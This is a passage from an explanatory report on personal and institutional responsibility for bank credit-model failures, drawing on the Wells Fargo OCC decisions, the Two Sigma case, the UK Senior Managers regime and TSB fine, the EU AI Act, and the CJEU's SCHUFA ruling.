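Wells Fargo's policies required Russ Anderson to provide "credible challenge", defined as communicating an alternative view based on expertise and professional judgement. This is close to the effective challenge that supervisors expect of validators. In the OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), Hsu concluded that Russ Anderson had known the sales goals were unreasonable and had not properly challenged them.

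She replied that her superiors already knew about the problem and that she could not change the goals on her own. Hsu rejected both defences because, in his view, she still had to press for change, for example by arguing for tighter controls on new accounts or a rule against dismissing staff who missed their goals.

She also said she had objected orally, but Hsu gave this no weight because nothing in the record supported it. In October 2013 she had written in emails that she did not understand one of the sales goals and that her own family needed only one savings account. Hsu cited this as evidence that she knew the goals made no sense for many customers. A validator who writes privately to a colleague that a model looks weak, then approves it, would leave the same kind of evidence.

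Hsu also found that she had misled examiners in 2015, which she denies. One dispute was over the thresholds the bank used to pick out suspicious employees for investigation. She said she had told the OCC about them in 2013, but Hsu held that she should have disclosed them again when examiners asked how the bank detected misconduct, especially because the bank had changed them since 2013. A validator could face a similar complaint for describing last year's tests to an examiner without mentioning that the bank had since loosened its alarm thresholds.

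#### Testing the biggest risks

A second OCC decision, *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025), contains the findings against the auditors. The bank had ranked sales practices among its greatest risks, so Hsu expected Julian's audit plan to cover them. In 2014 the auditors examined telephone and online sales but not sales in the branches, where the trouble was.

They did plan a 2015 audit that would have covered branch sales practices. In October 2015 McLinko approved a narrower version that left sales practices out. Reports to the board's audit committee in November 2015 and February 2016 still said the audit would cover them. McLinko did not tell Julian about the change until March 2016.

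Julian argued that his staff had monitored the business instead. Hsu answered that monitoring was meant to track how risky the business was, which Julian already knew, and that only testing the controls could show whether they worked. Likewise, watching a credit model's stability index is monitoring, while back-testing its forecasts is testing.

#### Staying independent

McLinko told the division he audited that he was a partner, and told his team that he wanted the division's leaders to see them as "more of a partner verses an auditor". He also let Russ Anderson change a draft audit report. Hsu found that McLinko had lost his independence. Examiners testified that auditors could be partners of the company, but not of the business they were auditing.

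A validator has to talk to developers to understand a model, and should let them correct factual mistakes in a report. The danger comes when developers can also soften the report's conclusion. Keeping each draft, with a note of who asked for which change and why, would help to distinguish factual corrections from attempts to soften the conclusion.

#### What counted as reckless?

The OCC could fine the three for unsafe or unsound practices only if they had been reckless. Hsu applied a test from an earlier appeals court decision, under which a person is reckless if they are consciously indifferent to a known or obvious risk of substantial harm. Knowing about a risk and failing to act appropriately is enough to meet that test. A validator who saw the shortage of self-employed borrowers in the training data, understood it and said nothing might count as reckless.

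The OCC did not have to calculate how much of the bank's loss each auditor had caused. Hsu put the loss from the scandal at more than $3 billion and found that the auditors' failures had made it worse by delaying the response. By that reasoning, an examiner could show that a validator's silence had contributed to a loss without calculating the validator's share.

Julian and McLinko argued that the OCC should have judged them only by the professional standards for internal auditors. Hsu relied mainly on the OCC's handbook and rules for large banks, and also cited Wells Fargo's policies. A bank's internal model policy may therefore matter more in a case against a validator now that federal guidance is less detailed.

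### How the Wells Fargo cases ended

Hsu ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million and banned her from banking. He fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. All three asked federal appeals courts to overturn the decisions, and the OCC settled before any court ruled.

| | Original demand, 2020 | Decision, January 2025 | Settlement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ Anderson, risk officer | $5 million and a ban | $10 million and a ban | $0 and no ban |
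| Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| McLinko, audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

The OCC announced the auditors' settlements in April 2025. Julian had earned more than $12 million from the bank between 2012 and 2016. His fine fell from more than half of that amount to less than 1% of it. Both men accepted personal cease-and-desist orders.

Russ Anderson settled with the OCC on 22 October 2025. Her consent order replaced the earlier orders against her, according to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025). She also accepted a cease-and-desist order (OCC, 2025). If she works at a bank again, she must show the consent order to its president or chief executive.

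She took the result as proof that the case had been weak. An OCC spokesperson told American Banker (*OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*) that each action was warranted and that millions of dollars of her pay had gone back to the bank. Christopher McNeil, the retired administrative law judge who had heard the cases, guessed that the OCC settled because it did not expect the appeals courts to support it.

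One risk for the OCC was that it had tried the cases before its own judge. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that people have a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US securities regulator, seeks to fine them for fraud. The business lobby argued for the same right in OCC cases, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Anderson v. OCC* (2025). The question remains contested. A federal appeals court in Chicago has let the FDIC keep using in-house proceedings, but called the decision "close and challenging", according to Law360's *In 'Close' Call, 7th Circ. Backs FDIC In-House Enforcement*.

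No court reviewed Hsu's findings, so a validator's lawyer can fairly say that the OCC gave up most of the penalties rather than defend them. The decisions still show in unusual detail what a US bank regulator wanted from people in control roles. The process was also punishing in itself, as Russ Anderson spent years under investigation and feared bankruptcy. Wells Fargo's insurance paid the three defendants' legal fees, which probably came to tens of millions of dollars. A validator should find out whether the bank's insurance covers staff below the top executives.

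### What record protects a validator who objected?

The Wells Fargo decisions suggest that a validator should object in writing to someone who can act, even if that person already knows about the problem. An OCC examiner testified that a proper warning describes the problem, its root cause, how it could hurt the bank and what managers should do about it.

In the example, a good warning would say that the self-employed made up only 5% of the training data, that the model's forecast for them was unreliable, and that the bank should stop at 200 loans until it had results. If the head of lending refused, the validator should record the refusal and tell the chief risk officer. When the stability index passed the danger threshold in June, the validator should send another warning.

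Julian reasonably argued that repeating warnings the board had already heard would bury the important ones. If a validator marks all 60 findings in a report as urgent, managers can't tell which ones matter. But Hsu replied that the misconduct had continued for nearly four years, so the warnings had plainly not worked. He also feared that accepting Julian's argument would let anyone escape the duty by pointing to someone else who knew. A validator can meet both concerns by ranking the findings and repeating only the serious ones that remain open.

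A validator who keeps a written record can still lose their job. Federal law protects bank employees from retaliation if they report possible violations of law or gross mismanagement to a federal banking regulator or the attorney general, but not if they only send a memo to their boss.

### Two Sigma and the altered models

Two Sigma, a New York firm, uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. In January 2025 the SEC found that by March 2019 employees had recognised weaknesses in how the firm protected some of its models, but that the firm did not fix them until August 2023. In the meantime, one modeller made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid affected clients $165 million and agreed to $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings.

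In September 2025 the SEC sued the modeller, Jian Wu, for fraud, and federal prosecutors brought criminal charges. The SEC alleges, but has not proven, that Wu presented new models as making different predictions from the firm's existing models, then secretly changed the settings that kept the predictions different. A model that mostly repeats other models' predictions adds little, so the alleged changes would have made Wu's work look more valuable than it was. The firm paid Wu about $23 million for 2022.

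A credit-model developer could do something similar by changing a setting after validation. The bank would then be lending with a model the validator hadn't tested. Banks can guard against this by storing a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files, when the validator approves them. Any later change to the files produces a different code, and the system can block the model until someone approves the new version.

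The SEC also faulted Two Sigma for making some departing employees declare that they had not filed complaints with any government agency. This matters to validators because someone who has seen managers ignore a warning may speak to a regulator only after leaving.

### Concealment, silence and honest error

| Conduct | Who | Public consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Two Sigma's modeller, as alleged | SEC lawsuit and criminal charges |
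| Silence about a known risk | Wells Fargo's two auditors, as the OCC found | $8.5 million in fines, later cut to $150,000 |
| Honest error | JPMorgan's modeller | None known |

Russ Anderson was accused of both staying silent and misleading examiners. Her former boss, Carrie Tolstedt, pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, so lying to a bank supervisor can lead to a criminal record even when the underlying business failure does not.

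This ranking makes sense if the goal is to improve models. If regulators fined modellers for every wrong formula, modellers would have a reason to hide their mistakes, and the bank would learn about them later. But the penalty for staying silent has to be worse than the consequences of speaking up, and in 2025 it may not have been. An auditor who expects to lose a well-paid job for challenging a powerful division has little reason to fear a $50,000 fine nine years later.

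The public record shows what regulators punish, but not how often an honest mistake ends a career, because employers can deal with modellers and validators privately. A bank may dismiss a developer for a bad formula or pass over a validator for promotion without anyone outside hearing of it.

### Can a bank recover money from an outside validator?

Small banks often hire consulting firms to validate their models. The firm typically promises an independent review that follows supervisors' guidance and a report that ranks its findings. It usually makes clear that it promises nothing about future losses and relied on information from the bank, and it limits its liability, often to its fee. If the bank in the example had paid $60,000 for a validation with liability limited to the fee, it could recover no more than $60,000 from the firm, however much it lost.

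In 2006, federal regulators warned banks that it was unsafe to sign contracts limiting the liability of the firms that audit their financial statements. The warning did not cover other consulting work, so a bank may accept a limit on a validator's liability that it should refuse for its auditor.

Audit firms have paid large sums over their audits of banks that later failed. After the First National Bank of Keystone in West Virginia failed in 1999, a federal judge ordered the accounting firm Grant Thornton to pay the FDIC about $25 million for its careless audit. In 2019 PwC paid the FDIC $335 million to settle claims over its audits of Colonial Bank, which had failed a decade earlier. There appears to be no public record of a comparable recovery from a model-validation firm. Validators have no equivalent of the detailed auditing standards that helped the FDIC prove carelessness, and a bank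 that ignored a validator's findings would struggle to show that better findings would have made a difference.

Regulators have trouble penalizing outside reviewers as well. The OCC also fined Grant Thornton over Keystone, but a federal appeals court overturned the fine in 2008 because the firm's audit was not part of conducting the bank's business. A validator that only writes a report could make the same argument.

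Changing a report to please the client is riskier. In 2014 New York's banking regulator made PwC pay $25 million because its consultants, at a Japanese bank's request, had removed a warning from a report on the bank's transactions with sanctioned countries. The report did not concern a model, but a validator that deleted a finding about the self-employed because the bank's managers objected would be in a similar position.

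An outside validation may therefore help the bank's managers more than its finances. Where the law lets officers rely in good faith on outside experts, as Georgia's does, managers can cite the validation report if the loans go bad. The report protects them only if it covered the use that caused the loss. A validation that tested the model only on people with permanent jobs would not protect managers who then used it on the self-employed.

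## How do the United Kingdom and the European Union assign responsibility?

British regulators make banks name senior managers in advance and write down what each one is responsible for, whereas in the United States investigators usually have to work out who was responsible for a model after a loss. The European Union divides duties between the company that supplies a credit-scoring system and the lender that uses it, and gives rights to the people being scored.

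### Named managers in the United Kingdom

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators found it hard to punish senior bankers, who could often say that a committee had made the decision or that nobody had told them about the problem. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how they treat customers.

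Regulators must approve a person before a bank can appoint them to a senior management function, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. Each application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business that person answers for. The bank also keeps a map of all these responsibilities, so that every part of the business has a senior manager. Loan officers don't need the regulators' approval, but they must follow basic conduct rules, such as acting with due skill, care and diligence.

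The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two grounds for acting against a senior manager. One is failing to take the steps regulators could reasonably expect the manager to take to prevent a rule breach in their own area. The other is breaking a conduct rule, such as the requirement to take reasonable steps to control their business effectively. Parliament first voted to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but it reversed this in 2016, and the burden of proof now lies with the regulator.

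A loss alone is therefore not enough. In the example, the PRA could argue that the bank broke its duty to have effective risk management when it lent to 2,000 self-employed people without testing the model on them. It would then have to show that the senior manager responsible for personal lending had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

No senior management function exists specifically for AI, and the regulators have told Parliament that they don't need one. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention to fall mostly on the chief operations officer, who normally runs a bank's technology, and on the chief risk officer. But the firm doubts that a manager who handles credit applications could avoid responsibility by pointing to those two. Several managers could be answerable for the same model, each for their own part.

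### A named manager for model risk

The PRA also expects large banks to make their most suitable senior manager responsible for the whole framework for managing model risk. The governance principle in its supervisory statement SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks*, sets this expectation, which has been in effect since May 2024. The statement's other four principles cover identifying models and ranking them by risk, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from a weak model.

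The consultancy Deloitte explains in *From principle to practice* that a bank may name more than one accountable manager. A named manager can delegate tasks but stays accountable for the framework, and must attest every year to whether the bank complies with the principles. SR 26-2 does not call for a named manager.

The named manager is responsible for the system of controls, not for every wrong score. Suppose the head of personal lending told nobody about the move into lending to self-employed borrowers. The manager in charge of model risk could defend themselves by showing that the bank had a working rule for reporting new uses of a model. If no such rule existed, or if validators had no power to limit a model's use, that manager would find it much harder to defend themselves.

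SS1/23 covers only banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, according to the PRA's policy statement *Model risk management principles for banks*. Most small lenders fall outside it, but they still have senior managers with written responsibilities, so British regulators can start with a named person even where the model principles don't apply.

The person named as responsible for a model may not understand it. In October 2025 a Bank of England official told MPs that only 34% of management felt they fully understood the models they used, according to UK Parliament's transcript. The figure came from a survey the Bank ran with the FCA.

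### TSB and its supplier

The best test so far of personal responsibility for a supplier came from a failed computer migration, not a credit model. In April 2018 TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its services to a new platform that technology subsidiaries of its Spanish owner, Banco Sabadell, had built and were to run. The customer data arrived safely, but online, telephone and mobile banking failed, and the problems affected all 550 branches. TSB paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. In December 2022 the two regulators fined the bank £48.65 million.

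Four months later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early. His statement of responsibilities put him in charge of TSB's information technology, and he was also responsible for its relationship with the Sabadell subsidiaries, so the PRA did not have to work out whose job it had been to check the supplier.

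About two weeks before the move, the supplier wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform was ready. Parts of the letter only described what the supplier expected of work still to be done. Some tests were unfinished, and several subcontractors had attached conditions to their own assurances. In the memo recommending that TSB go ahead, Abarca wrote that he was satisfied TSB could rely on the letter, but he did not explain why. He had not checked whether the supplier had questioned what its subcontractors told it, and the board's papers did not include the letter.

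The PRA also faulted Abarca for not making sure that TSB formally reassessed the supplier after TSB moved a few services in advance and each move ran into problems. The subcontractors had contracts in the form that the PRA's rules require, but this did not excuse him. The PRA concluded that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position.

Unlike the US regulators in the Wells Fargo and Two Sigma cases, the PRA fined a manager only for checking too little. In its notice, the PRA does not accuse Abarca of hiding anything, and it credits him with a leading part in an earlier decision to postpone the move.

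The same reasoning would apply to a credit model. If the vendor in the example wrote that its model "should perform well" on self-employed borrowers and that tests would follow, a senior manager who passed this on to the board as proof would be in roughly Abarca's position. A manager who asked for the test results, and stopped the lending when they didn't arrive, would have a good defence even if the loans later went bad.

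The comparison with TSB has limits. TSB's move visibly failed within hours, and nobody could blame the economy, whereas a manager whose loans default two years later has more room to argue about causes. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal examined how the PRA had applied the test. Abarca's fine was also small, at about 0.2% of what TSB paid the two regulators.

### What do British regulators expect for AI?

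The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) criticised the regulators for doing too little about the risks of AI. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers need before they can say that they acted reasonably. It also called for stress tests built around AI and asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties, which would bring them under the financial regulators' direct oversight.

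The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA replied in April. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (2026) reports that all three denied they were waiting to see what happened and said existing rules already covered AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Bank intended to build on its model risk principles during 2026, and that the Treasury expected to make its first decisions on designating critical third parties that year. The critical third party rules are for suppliers whose failure could disrupt the financial system, so a small vendor of credit models is very unlikely to qualify.

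The FCA then published the Mills Review, a study by its executive director Sheldon Mills of how AI will change retail finance. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that no firm consulted had asked to change the senior managers' accountability model, though firms did want clearer guidance. Mills thought personal accountability would be particularly useful in a technology race, when firms may come to treat fines as a cost of doing business. The review recommended that the FCA clarify how senior managers can show they took reasonable steps as AI becomes more autonomous.

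Addleshaw Goddard illustrates the difficulty with the example of a manager who approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. Advisers have warned that the technology will sometimes fail in ways nobody can fully prevent, and the bank has put imperfect safeguards in place. In 95% of cases, customers get the same result as before, in two days instead of a month. In the other 5%, the tool fails badly. The firm sees strong arguments that the manager is not personally to blame, but considers the question open.

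Five percent of 10,000 applicants is 500 people, which seems too many to accept for the sake of speed unless the bank can find them quickly and put things right. A better test of the manager may be how soon they learned of the failures and how they responded. The PRA judged Abarca partly by his response to the problems with the early moves.

The FCA published its guidance on 19 October as a set of examples of good and poor practice. The guidance concentrates on the treatment of consumers, on governance and accountability, and on keeping services running, according to LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which carries an analysis by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The warning reported in O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026) recalls the TSB case. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples did little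 to clarify what regulators expect, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). A British bank can therefore say who is responsible for its credit model, but that person still can't be sure how much checking is enough.

### The EU's AI Act: supplier and lender

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk, which subjects them to its strictest requirements short of a ban. This category excludes fraud-detection systems and models that score only companies, though a self-employed person borrowing in their own name counts as an individual. Systems that follow rules written entirely by people don't count as AI under the Act, so most of the German traffic-light systems in HIIG's study would fall outside it.

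Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Providers must manage risks, use training data that suitably represent the people the system will assess, document how the system works, write instructions for users and monitor its performance after the sale. A bank that builds its own credit model is the provider of that model.

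The lender, as deployer, must follow the system's instructions for use, make sure its input data are suitable, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses such a system and assess how its use of credit scoring could affect people's fundamental rights. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask the lender to explain the system's part in it.

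The Act divides the $1.8 million problem differently according to the facts.

| What happened | The vendor, as provider | The bank, as deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor sold the model for all borrowers, but few in its training data were self-employed | May have broken the duty on representative data | Followed the instructions, but still had to monitor the results |
| The instructions limited the model to people with permanent jobs, and the bank ignored them | Probably complied | Broke the duty to follow the instructions |
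| The bank rebuilt the model for the self-employed without the vendor | No longer the provider of the changed version | May have become the provider, with all of a provider's duties |

Article 14, on human oversight, is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. The provider must design the system so that its overseers can stay aware of this bias and disregard or reverse the system's output. The lender must choose overseers with enough training and authority to do so.

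Experiments with loan officers only partly support Article 14, because it does not mention the risk that officers will reject good recommendations. Reminding officers to be sceptical could make their decisions worse if they have no information beyond what the model uses. The article seems better suited to staff who can get additional information by talking to applicants.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems already in use by the starting date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so an old credit model could stay exempt for years.

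The largest fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower limit for small companies. The Act protects people affected by AI, but it does not give a bank the right to recover its loan losses from a vendor. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

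### When the scoring company makes the decision

European data protection law already applies to credit scores, whatever technology produces them. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids decisions that significantly affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. A company may make such decisions if a law allows them, if a contract with the person requires them, or if the person has explicitly agreed. In the last two cases, it must offer human intervention and a chance to contest the outcome.

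In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this article to SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to a person the court called OQ after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms, withheld the weights as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision.

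The court disagreed. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, the applicant might get an explanation from neither company, because the lender would not know how the bureau had reached the score and the bureau would have no duty to explain it.

The SCHUFA ruling relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If a lender refuses everyone below 600 and sends scores between 600 and 700 to an analyst, the scoring company has probably made the decision for an applicant with 590. For an applicant with 650, it depends on how freely the analyst decides. If the analyst always follows the score, the scoring company has probably still made the decision. SCHUFA could fairly object that the lender chose the cut-off,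 but the ruling does not release the lender, which may be making an automated decision of its own.

The ruling applies to companies that calculate scores themselves. A vendor that licenses software for the bank to run, and never handles applicants' data, is probably not making the decision. A US appeals court made a similar distinction when it held that Fannie Mae was not a credit bureau.

In February 2025 the same court considered how much a scoring company must explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested the customer might not pay. The judges held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. Handing over an algorithm or a complex formula is not enough, but telling the customer how far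 different personal data would have changed the result could be.

An explanation of how a different input would have changed the score is more useful to an applicant than a list of the model's most important inputs, which can vary from one SHAP run to the next. Suppose a person with a score of 590 learns that card utilisation of 40% instead of 85% would have produced a score of 610. If their credit file is missing a card limit, they have a reason to look for the error and a way to show that it mattered.

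The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a defence. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. EU countries may not exclude trade secrets from disclosure in advance.

Lenders gained a similar duty in November 2026, when the EU's new consumer credit directive began to apply. When a lender assesses a consumer's creditworthiness automatically, the consumer can ask for a person to step in, explain the assessment and review the decision.

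### Why the new product liability rules won't repay the bank

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless, and a court can order the maker to disclose evidence.

The bank cannot claim under the directive for a bad loan. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. A bad loan causes purely financial loss, which the directive excludes. A wrongly refused applicant has little more chance of compensation, because discrimination alone does not create a claim either.

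The bank may get more from ordinary contract law. German courts examine standard terms even between businesses and generally don't let a vendor use them to limit its liability for gross negligence. British law requires many such limits to be reasonable. The $400,000 cap in the example might therefore be unenforceable if the vendor had carelessly ignored failed tests on the self-employed. A cap that the two sides had actually negotiated would be much more likely to hold up. The bank would still have to prove that the model caused the loss.

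### The same loans in London, Frankfurt and Washington

Suppose a bank with $2 billion in assets made the example's $200 million of loans in each city, with the same vendor's model, the same self-employed borrowers and the same warning in June. The AI Act's duties for credit scoring do not yet apply.

| | London | Frankfurt | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer first | The senior manager responsible for personal lending | The bank's management board, jointly | The bank |
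| Main test | Did the manager take reasonable steps? | Did the board organise and control the business properly? | Was the lending imprudent, and was material harm likely? |
| Who must explain a refusal based almost entirely on a bureau's score | Mainly the lender | The credit bureau, and often the lender too | The lender |
| The vendor's exposure for the loan losses | Contract | Contract | Contract |

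Supervisors in London would start with the statement of responsibilities and ask that manager what they did when the stability index passed the danger threshold in June. The first person questioned would not necessarily be the first to be fined. The PRA fined TSB before it fined Abarca, whose penalty came almost five years after the failure. The head of personal lending might also rank too low to be a senior manager in the legal sense, in which case the executive above would have to explain the oversight.

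German banking law makes a bank's managing directors jointly responsible for its organisation. The financial supervisor, BaFin, expects a bank to analyse the risks before it enters a new kind of business, and would ask for this analysis if a bank began lending to the self-employed. BaFin can warn directors or demand their removal. The European Central Bank normally takes over direct supervision of banks with more than €30 billion in assets.

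The directors' own bank may also sue them over the $1.8 million. If it is a stock corporation, they must prove that they acted with proper care, whereas in Britain a regulator has to prove a lack of proper care. The German loan officer is much safer, because labour courts make employees pay nothing for slight carelessness and only a share of the loss for ordinary carelessness.

EU law is moving towards the British method. Banking rules that member states had to adopt by January 2026 require a statement of each director's and senior manager's duties, and a map of who reports to whom. German boards remain jointly responsible, but investigators should be able to see more easily which director was in charge of lending.

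In the US, the OCC or FDIC would struggle to show material harm and might make only an informal observation. The bank's size matters less to the basic tests in the UK and EU, although supervisors there also look harder at large banks.

An applicant wrongly refused by an automatic score has the most protection in Frankfurt. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts because it came after Britain left the EU. Parliament also loosened the British rule on automated decisions in 2025. A refused applicant in London can still complain free of charge to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order a lender to pay compensation. An applicant in Washington has no general right to have a person review the refusal.
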